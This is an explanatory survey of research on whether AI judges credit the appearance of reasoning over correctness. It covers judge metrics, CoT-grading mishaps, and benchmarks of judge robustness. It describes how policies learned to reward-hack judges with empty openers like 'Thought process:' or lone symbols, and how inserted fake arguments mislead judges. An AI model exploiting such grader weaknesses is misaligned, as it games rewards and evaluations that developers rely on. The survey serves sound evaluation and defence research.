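# Do AI judges reward the appearance of reasoning over its correctness?

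## How AI judges grade answers, and how to separate credit for looks from credit for correctness

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers from other models or from people. The practice spread from 2023 onward, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive and many answers have no fixed form that a simple program could check. Researchers now use judges' verdicts to score models on benchmarks and to train new ones.

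The answers also changed over the same years. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer, and even short answers tend to come with headings, numbered steps and an explanation. This text can help a grader, since a mistake in a written step is easier to find than a mistake behind a bare number, but it can also make a wrong answer look like careful work. Testing whether AI judges give credit for that look is hard partly because the most obvious score for a judge, how often it agrees with the truth, can go up while the judge gets worse at telling right from wrong.

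### What a judge reads and what it returns

A judge's prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more candidate answers, the grading criteria and sometimes a reference answer, which is a known correct answer, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026). In pointwise judging the judge scores a single answer, in pairwise judging it picks the better of two, and in listwise judging it ranks a longer set. Pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise judging suits tasks that need an absolute mark, such as feedback to students. Pointwise judging also tests credit for looks more directly, because a judge that accepts a single wrong answer has made an error, whereas one that must choose between two wrong answers can pick the longer one without calling it correct.

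A judge can check correctness much more easily when it has a reference answer. In one prompt from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and must output 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. Without a reference, the judge has only its own knowledge and the response itself, so presentation can affect the grade more.

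Some judges grade with a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry points, and the rubric itself can include credit for visible reasoning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write the rubrics, and its prompt asks for a criterion labeled "Important" wherever reasoning should come before the final answer. A judge that gives points for written steps under such a rubric is following its instructions, so a study shouldn't count those points as bias in the judge.

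A judge may see the model's reasoning trace along with its final answer, or only the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested the same judges both ways. Developers face the same choice with the graders that set rewards in training. OpenAI aims to keep its models' traces away from these graders because it monitors the traces for misbehaviour and fears that grading them would make them less revealing. It restated that aim in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the trace), after finding that some graders had accidentally seen the traces. In its review of that post, Redwood Research adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes of models such as Opus 4.6.

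### Where the verdicts go

On a benchmark, the share of answers that the judge accepts becomes the model's score. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and the system keeps the one that the judge rates highest, so a convincing wrong answer has several chances to appear and be chosen. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, and training makes the model, known as the policy, produce more of the kinds of answer that earn high rewards. The same verdict often serves two of these purposes. *SeekJudge* (2026), on agents that operate computers, notes that the benchmark score and the reward both depend on deciding whether an agent has completed its task.

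A reward model is any model that turns an answer into such a score. The traditional kind learns from people's preferences between answers and returns a number without an explanation, but a general language model with a grading prompt can also serve as one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward for Alibaba's Qwen3 models: fixed rules, a large language model that scored responses against a reference answer, and a reward model that learned from human preferences and used no reference.

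Any imperfect reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing better at the intended task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early case in which models produced wordy evaluations of their own work that fooled the rubric's grader. To detect hacking, a researcher needs a second measure that is not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge from a different model family and treated divergence between the two judges' scores as the sign of hacking. This method misses any weakness that both judges share. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, avoided the problem by comparing final answers with known solutions that the judge never saw. In one experiment with grade-school mathematics, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers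 stayed near 20%.

Rewards also differ in which part of a solution they score. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of reward as unambiguous and needing few resources, and its leading example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But a single score for a long solution does not show which step failed. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, usually with a process reward model (PRM), which has to be trained on some source of information about what makes a step good. Outcome reward models take in the whole solution, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes them as evaluating the final answer without examining the reasoning. Their scores could therefore depend on how the steps look, a possibility that only a mechanical check of the final answer rules out.

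### Measuring a judge

Let *a* be the true share of correct answers in a set. For a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The other measures can be calculated from *a*, TPR and FPR.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pass rate: share of all answers accepted | *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR |
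| Agreement with the truth | *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × (1 − FPR) |
| Discrimination | TPR − FPR |
| Judge–truth gap | pass rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR) |
| Leniency | FPR ÷ (1 − discrimination) |

The formula for leniency comes from a model in *Judging the Judges* (2024). The model assumes that the judge properly assesses some fraction of the answers and guesses on the rest, saying "correct" with a fixed probability. Discrimination is then the fraction properly assessed, and leniency is the probability that the judge says "correct" when guessing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) instead uses "leniency" for the judge's total minus the true total, which is closer to the judge–truth gap.

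Real judges can be very lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check feedback on faulty high-school computer programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid feedback, was therefore below 25 points. Testing them only on valid feedback would have made them look excellent.

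*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference a judge measures between two models equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's discrimination, which the paper calls by its older statistical name, Youden's J. With a discrimination of 40 points, a real lead of ten points shows up as four. The result assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, and this assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. One was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's discrimination was about 9 points on that model's answers and 38 on the other model's.

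The gap between a judge's pass rate and a model's true accuracy depends on how accurate the model is, even if the judge's error rates are constant. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that, with constant error rates, the pass rate overstates a weak model's accuracy and understates a strong model's, so somewhere in between the errors cancel and the gap is zero.

### What showing the reasoning does

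Tu and colleagues define the effect of the trace for a single answer as the verdict with the trace minus the verdict without it, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. This effect has to be averaged separately over right answers, where it gives the change in TPR and a rise is good, and over wrong answers, where it gives the change in FPR and a rise is bad. The change in discrimination is the change in TPR minus the change in FPR.

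Suppose a hypothetical judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when it is given only the final answer. When it is also shown the reasoning, it accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones.

| | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 90% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 50% | 80% |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 15 points |
| Agreement, if 94% of answers are right | 87.6% | 90.5% |
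| Judge–truth gap, if 94% are right | −6.4 points | +0.1 points |
| Agreement, if 25% are right | 60% | 38.75% |
| Judge–truth gap, if 25% are right | +35 points | +58.75 points |

Every row uses the same judge, and the reasoning makes it much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet on the easy set, its agreement rises by almost three points and its judge–truth gap nearly disappears. Agreement rises here whenever more than six in seven answers are right, because the small gain on right answers then outweighs the large loss on the few wrong ones. So agreement alone can't show whether a judge has used the reasoning well or has just become more likely to mark answers correct.

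Something very close to this happened in experiments by Tu and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, judged its own answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, adding the trace raised agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions where 23.2% were right, agreement fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. On both sets, however, the trace made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to 87% in mathematics and from 50% to 86% on the factual questions. Discrimination, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, fell from about 36 points to 13 and from 35 to 10. Agreement rose in mathematics because most of the answers there were right, so a judge that accepted more answers was correct more often. The mathematics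 figures rest on only some 30 wrong answers. The prompt also told the judge to say "certain" if it was sure and "uncertain" otherwise, so part of the change may be in confidence.

What a fall in discrimination means depends on the model used to explain it. On the guessing model above, the invented judge went from properly assessing 40% of the answers to 15%. In signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions, each answer makes a stronger or weaker impression of being right. The impressions left by right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, and the judge accepts whatever falls above a threshold. If the invented judge only lowered its threshold until 80% of wrong answers passed, it would also accept about 98% of right ones, and discrimination would drop from 40 points to 18. Most of the fall to 15 points would then come from leniency, which a stricter threshold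 could correct. A policy in training would receive the same undeserved reward whichever explanation is right.

Traces can also make judges stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They kept the recommendation and reviews fixed but varied the trace from nothing to a long account of checks supposedly made. The judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every trace length, but the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A study that tested only wrong answers would have missed this harm. Because the judges could always see the review that exposed each error, the experiment provides little evidence about errors a judge would have to work out for itself.

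### What a clean test needs

Adding a natural reasoning trace makes an answer look more reasoned, but it also gives the judge new information, some of which may expose an error. Traces that lead to right answers probably also differ in content from traces that lead to wrong ones. A clean test needs two kinds of edit to separate looks from correctness. The first changes only the looks, for instance by adding step labels or a more assured tone to a solution while keeping its claims the same, and the judge's verdict should not change. The second makes a sound solution wrong without changing how it looks, for instance by altering one number, and the verdict should flip.

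*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge two scores: how often it keeps its verdict when an edit preserves the substance, and how often it changes its verdict when an edit alters the substance. Both are needed, because a judge that always says "correct" gets a perfect first score and a judge that reverses itself at every edit gets a perfect second one. Seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They averaged 0.945 on the first score and 0.319 on the second, so they rarely changed their verdict when only the wording changed, but missed about two thirds of the changes in substance. Overclaiming is a matter of degree, so these figures may not apply to arithmetic problems, where an answer is simply right or wrong. The design does apply to them, and the *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges,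 uses a similar one, with edits that reverse an answer's meaning alongside changes to layout, phrasing and length.

There are three competing views of what such tests will find. The first is that judges reward the look of reasoning itself. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a paper on the judging of research ideas, makes this claim in its title. The second is that capable judges use visible reasoning as evidence to catch errors, as Tu and colleagues saw some of their stronger judges do. The third, which Zhou defends, is that judges err because they assess an answer without first solving the problem themselves.

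## The view that AI judges credit the look of reasoning

The case for this view rests on answers that have only the appearance of reasoning. Suppose a judge accepts an answer that consists only of the words "Thought process:". The judge can't be crediting a correct result or a sound step, because the answer contains neither, so it seems to be responding to the suggestion that reasoning will follow. The case is stronger if the judge has a reference answer, because it could then notice the mismatch without doing any mathematics.

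Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) named the fault "fake reasoning bias" in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. They suggest that it could come from training data, where phrases like "let me think" often precede a conclusion, so models learn to accept whatever follows. If so, a policy could earn its reward by writing such phrases without doing the reasoning.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across this by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on 30,000 questions. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as judge and rewarded each answer that it judged to match a reference answer. During training, the small model's answers shrank to under 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought process:",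 and most of its other answers were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

### Which judges accept an empty answer

To test whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses that contain no answer. Some are openers like the one above, and others are just a punctuation mark or a blank space. The team submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets. Two of the sets mix many subjects. The other three cover mathematics, from easiest to hardest: GSM8K, MATH (harder school problems) and AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. The judges saw the question, the response and the reference answer. Every acceptance was a false positive, because none of the responses answers the question. The table gives the false-positive rates for "Thought process:" in percent, and its last column gives the average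 over all ten responses and all five sets.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 | 76.1 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 73.8 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 20.3 | 14.7 | 24.2 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 | 14.6 |
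| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Omni-Judge | 54.1 | 26.2 | 7.7 | 38.6 | 1.5 | 14.3 |
| General-Verifier | 17.3 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 55.2 | 87.0 | 9.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.5 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The first seven are general-purpose models, and the last five are specialized for checking answers. The rates vary too much for a single figure to describe AI judges in general. Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), yet it accepted the empty responses five times as often.

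Fine-tuning fixed this weakness fairly easily. Zhao and colleagues took an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 bad ones. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini solve problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically just restates the task. They labelled them all as incorrect, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set and called the results Master-RMs. Both models rejected the ten empty responses nearly every time, although none of the ten had appeared in the added data. The training did not make the models too strict. The smaller one's agreement with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

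However, much of this robustness may come from the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same 7B model on those examples alone, already had an average false-positive rate of only 1.1%. The extra examples helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM still accepted the opener 10.9% of the time. Even a judge that rejects answers with no content may accept a full solution that is wrong, especially if the judge has no reference answer.

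### What an accepted opener shows

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that judges reward the look of reasoning, because several judges accepted a blank space, which doesn't look like reasoning, just as often. The false-positive rates below are averages over the five test sets.

| Judge | "Thought process:" | Blank space |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.3% | 56.8% |
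| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 20.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.7% | 26.5% |
| o1 | 12.1% | 5.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and o1 favour the opener, and GPT-4o accepted two other openers 30% and 35% of the time, well above its rate for the blank. The look of reasoning may add something for these judges, but LLaMA3-70B accepted almost anything, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank twice as often as the opener. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the problems but another opener, about working step by step, for only 4%, which looks more like a quirk involving one string than a general tendency to credit the look of reasoning.

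Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes ignored the instruction to compare the response with the reference. It solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution. A judge that does this will accept the response whenever its own solution is right, whatever the response contains. They rarely saw this in other models, but they suspect it explains why the larger Qwen2.5 models (32 and 72 billion parameters) accepted more empty responses than the smaller ones (7 and 14 billion). This fault is different from crediting the text, and nearly the reverse of the one Zhou describes, in which the judge never solves the problem.

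As a partial check, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to zero on AIME, but only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning. Self-solving can't explain why the judge still accepted half of the empty responses on that dataset.

Another of their experiments bears on the hypothesis, though they don't present it that way. In the main test, the general-purpose judges had to answer with only yes or no. In this experiment, four of those judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the majority of five such verdicts decided the result. The table gives average false-positive rates for the ten empty responses, with the mathematics sets in order of difficulty.

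| Judge | Verdict only: GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Reasoning first: GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88% | 79% | 54% | 96% | 81% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 22% | 4% | 88% | 52% | 4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83% | 88% | 89% | 97% | 83% | 57% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79% | 86% | 82% | 78% | 43% | 8% |

When the judges reasoned first, all four accepted fewer empty responses as the problems got harder. Self-solving would produce this pattern, since a judge that fails to solve a problem has no answer of its own to approve. Qwen2.5-7B's jump from 13% to 88% on the easiest set is also consistent with self-solving, since the model apparently used its reasoning to work out the answer and then approved its own work. But the LLaMA models' acceptance rates did not fall with difficulty when they gave only a verdict. LLaMA3-70B accepted 89% of the empty responses to AIME problems, and it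 is hard to believe that it solved that many olympiad qualifiers without writing out any reasoning. Some other fault must explain this result, perhaps leniency towards a response it could not interpret.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that judges bring in their own answers. The study replaced reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 judges would still grade by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and judges often rejected responses that matched the replaced reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer. Overruling the reference is related to, but not the same as, the fault of a self-solving judge, which overlooks the response. Newer reasoning models largely avoided overruling the reference, and GPT-5 lost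 only 2.3 points on the same questions.

Self-solving can't fully explain the false positives, however. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 471 mathematics problems with a prompt that left out the question, and the model still accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of them. In Zhao and colleagues' own no-question test, the same model had accepted the same words on at most 12% of the problems in any mathematics set. The two prompts differed in wording and layout, so the false-positive rate evidently depends on both the judge and its prompt.

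The collapsed training run is ambiguous in a similar way. A policy is rewarded only for what it writes, and models ordinarily begin a solution with an opener, so a policy will probably write openers well before it tries a lone punctuation mark. Lyu and colleagues showed how much this matters by priming policies to write certain strings at different rates, then training them against judges known to accept those strings. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited a weakness, the first string it exploited had the highest product of the policy's writing rate and the judge's acceptance rate. It was also the string the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In two further runs, the judge accepted the opener more often than a lone symbol (86% against 69%), but the policy learned the symbol first because its priming had included more of it, and the opener took over later.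 In three control runs without priming, the policy exploited nothing within 300 training steps.

Policies also do not always settle on outputs that resemble reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, describes a study in which five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. The judge rewarded these empty outputs even though they contained no opener to mislead it.

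### Whether newer judges still fail

All the judges in Zhao and colleagues' main table date from 2025 or earlier. Lyu and colleagues also tested two open-weight Qwen models from 2026, again without showing them the question. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3.2%, so this opener now rarely works on them. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single symbol on 84.7%. A single symbol doesn't look like reasoning, so the look of reasoning can't explain this remaining weakness. Self-solving can't explain it either, because the model had no question to solve. Both models are mid-sized, and at least Qwen3.6 ran with its thinking mode off, so the results may not carry over to the strongest closed models.

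Small or older models don't always fail as judges. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer on xVerify-0.5B-I, a specialist model with half a billion parameters, and it accepted none of them on more than 0.4% of problems. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that models acting as graders tend to lean towards accepting answers, though not all do. One mathematics reward model in their survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

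### Fake reasoning beside real answers

A judge that mishandles empty answers may still cope with real ones. THEATER, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gives the judge two real answers to choose between and inserts text that imitates reasoning. Three of the six kinds of insertion are short cues placed between the answers: a repeated "wait", a remark such as "let me think", and a phrase signalling second thoughts. The other three are fake arguments for the wrong answer, placed after both answers. They are a brief appeal to expert or popular opinion, a flawed argument in several steps, and a staged reconsideration that starts out favouring the right answer and then switches to the wrong one.

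Wang and colleagues tested 17 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. Ten were reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, and seven were ordinary models. The models judged 100 pairs of answers from each of eight datasets. Four datasets consist of factual exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, with the options for each question cut to the right answer and one wrong one. The other four contain pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. They call these four subjective, but the label is loose, since one compares Python programs and another, Truthy-DPO, compares responses for factual accuracy.

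The short cues did moderate harm. The table averages the study's results over the three cues and the four datasets of each type.

| | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective tasks, accuracy without a cue | 73.8% | 68.8% |
| Subjective tasks, accuracy with a cue | 66.4% | 63.7% |
| Factual tasks, accuracy without a cue | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual tasks, accuracy with a cue | 82.5% | 78.9% |
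| Choices that stayed the same, subjective | 80.3% | 74.8% |
| Choices that stayed the same, factual | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Both types of model lost about twice as much accuracy on subjective tasks as on factual ones. The paper's summary reports larger drops, up to 14 points for ordinary models on Truthy-DPO, but the drops it reports for each of the three cues average about 9 points on that dataset.

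Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more susceptible than ordinary models, and they write in their abstract that reasoning models suffer sharper drops on subjective tasks. But with the short cues, reasoning models lost 5 points of accuracy on those tasks and ordinary models lost 7. The evidence for their conclusion is that reasoning models changed their choices more often. Some of that difference could be noise, because every model ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes output partly random, and they don't report how often a model changes its choice when it simply judges the same pair twice.

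The design also leaves it unclear why the short cues lowered accuracy. The wrong answer always came second, so the cues pushed judges towards the second answer. The judges may have given that answer credit for the thought that seemed to precede it. Or they may have taken "on second thought" in roughly its ordinary sense, as a doubt about the first answer. Putting the right answer second in half the pairs would have shown whether the cues can also raise accuracy. If they can, they favour the second answer whether it is right or wrong.

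The fake arguments did far more damage, at least on the two datasets where the study reports full results by model. The fake-argument experiment randomized the order of the answers, so the rows without an argument, taken from the short-cue experiment, are only a rough baseline.

| Insertion | Truthy-DPO: ordinary | Truthy-DPO: reasoning | Chemistry: ordinary | Chemistry: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
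| None | 65% | 63% | 78% | 76% |
| Appeal to opinion | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Argument in several steps | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| Pretended reconsideration | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

On chemistry, ordinary models did worse than chance, so they must often have followed the fake argument to the wrong answer. Reasoning models resisted better than ordinary models on chemistry but somewhat worse on Truthy-DPO, so it is hard to call either type more robust overall. Even GPT-5, one of the newest models in the study, chose the right chemistry answer only 58% to 64% of the time with a fake argument, compared with 83% to 94% with a short cue.

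These results show that inserted text can mislead a judge, but they don't fit the view very well. If judges responded to the look of reasoning, the longer arguments should have persuaded them more than a bare appeal to opinion. Instead, the appeal did the most harm on Truthy-DPO, and the three kinds of text barely differed on chemistry. The judges may simply have deferred to a stated verdict. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, repeats the claim that experts prefer an answer, says it needs to check, and ends by explaining why the experts would be right. The fake arguments were also separate from both answers, like a comment from a third party, whereas a policy in training can only add persuasive text to its own answer.

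Wang and colleagues tried two prompts as remedies. One told the judge to check the logic and disregard presentation, and the other asked it to reflect on whether superficial features had influenced it. On chemistry with short cues, the prompts raised reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 10 points and changed ordinary models' accuracy by between −2 and +8. On Truthy-DPO they mostly did not help, and the paper reports that the reflection prompt lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 8 points. That loss comes entirely from o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%; the other nine models did not change on average. Against the fake arguments on chemistry, the largest gain for ordinary models was nine points, from 43% to 52%, which is about chance.

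## The view that visible reasoning is evidence, which capable judges use

A reasoning trace, unlike an empty opener, usually gives a judge something to check. It shows which facts the model relied on, what it calculated and how it interpreted the question, and a mistake in any of these may be visible. A judge that changes its verdict after reading the trace may therefore be using evidence well. On this view, good reasoning should influence a judge because it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones, and weak judges go wrong because they can't tell good reasoning from bad. More capable judges should then make fewer such errors, much as expertise is supposed to protect people from bad explanations.

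### When a trace is good evidence

Bayes' rule says how far a trace should move a judge. Write the judge's confidence as odds: the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If the judge reads the trace and finds that it looks sound, then

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(looks sound | right) ÷ P(looks sound | wrong)

P(looks sound | right) is the share of right answers whose traces look sound to this judge, and P(looks sound | wrong) is the same share among wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. The table shows three invented cases, for a judge that starts out 50% or 25% confident in the answer.

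| Right answers with sound-looking traces | Wrong answers with sound-looking traces | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from 50% | Confidence, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% | 35% |
| 80% | 76% | 1.05 | 51% | 26% |

A judge would be wrong to ignore the trace when the ratio is 4, but when it is 1.05, wrong answers come with prose almost as good as that of right answers, so even a well-written trace should hardly change the judge's mind.

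The ratio depends on both the trace and the judge. A judge that can assess only whether the text flows may get a ratio near 1, while a judge that can redo the arithmetic gets a ratio of 4 from the same traces. This is the best argument for expecting capable judges to benefit from visible reasoning. But the ratio also depends on the model that wrote the trace, and it falls as that model's wrong answers become better written. Improvements in generators therefore counteract improvements in judges.

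Bayes' rule also gives a way to test whether a judge uses the trace correctly. Extra evidence, used correctly, can't make a judge less accurate on average, because the judge can always keep its verdict when the evidence is worthless. So if agreement with the truth clearly falls when the judge sees the trace, the judge is misusing it. A rise in agreement is weaker evidence that the judge is using the trace well, because agreement can also rise just because the judge becomes more lenient.

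### Ten judges with and without the trace

Tu and colleagues tested this view directly. They sampled 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (factual questions that combine several facts), GSM8K and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning traces and answers. Ten models then judged the answers with and without the traces, although not every judge saw every generator's work. They count DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and the other seven as weak.

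The paper reports "overconfidence" (accepting a wrong answer) and "conservativeness" (rejecting a right one) as shares of all answers. Dividing overconfidence by the share of answers that were wrong, and conservativeness by the share that were right, gives the error rates. For example, without the trace, Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted 38.2% of all answers on Natural Questions. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, its false-positive rate was 49.7%. The table gives the recomputed rates for that dataset, with Qwen3-8B as the generator. Each cell shows the rate for the answer alone, followed after the arrow by the rate for the answer with its trace.

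| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 84 → 96 | 35 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 → 81 | 84 → 94 | 34 → 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 80 | 95 → 94 | 20 → 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 92 | 90 → 97 | 13 → 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 → 74 | 94 → 94 | 36 → 19 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61 → 83 | 97 → 99 | 35 → 16 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 → 57 | 75 → 85 | 56 → 28 |
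| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 89 → 83 | 58 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 91 → 75 | 46 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 91 → 56 | 62 → 48 |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace, and their agreement with the truth fell, so by the Bayesian test they misused the trace. The three strong judges accepted fewer wrong answers, which Tu and colleagues describe as more selective behaviour, but they also rejected more right answers. Of the three, only DeepSeek-V3.1 got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

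A judge that becomes stricter can appear to become more skilled, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When it saw the reasoning trace, its agreement with the truth rose from 76% to 84%, but its discrimination fell by 13 points. Agreement rose because three quarters of the answers were wrong and Claude rejected more answers of every kind. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose because it became more lenient. Claude's strictness would still help a developer who keeps only the accepted answers, since 49% of those were right without the trace and 69% with it.

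Even DeepSeek-V3.1's improvement is fragile, because the set contained only 116 right answers and rejecting six more of them would have erased the gain. In signal detection terms, the judge's average impressions of right and wrong answers were about 1.5 standard deviations apart without the trace and 1.4 with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 seems to have moved to a better threshold for accepting answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

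The other datasets give the view little more support. On HotpotQA, the nine judges other than Claude, whose published figures there contradict each other, all discriminated worse with the trace. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 47 points to 25 and GPT-4o from 58 to 47. Tu and colleagues also built a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong MATH500 answers. On that set, GPT-4o fell from 91 points to 80 and Qwen3-14B from 60 to 13. Only Llama-3.1-8B gained, rising from 6 points to 27. It also gained on the unbalanced MATH500 set, so the effect may be real, but the view does not predict that one of the weakest judges in the study would benefit most.

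However, the design is unfair to this view in one respect, because the judges had to reply with a single word and could not reason in writing first. That gave them little chance to check a long trace step by step, so these results mostly describe how a trace affects a judge that reads it quickly.

### When wrong answers are as well written as right ones

The strong judges were no longer selective when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces. The next table gives discrimination on Natural Questions for three judges and all four generators, again without the trace and then with it.

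| Generator | Judge: Qwen3-8B | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35 → 10 | 58 → 54 | 46 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27 → 11 | 51 → 49 | 40 → 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 → 8 | 55 → 52 | 38 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51 → 8 | 77 → 9 | 61 → 5 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's traces raised the pass rate of all six judges that saw them, on both Natural Questions and GSM8K. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose from 17% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 63%. Claude's discrimination dropped from 80 points to 15.

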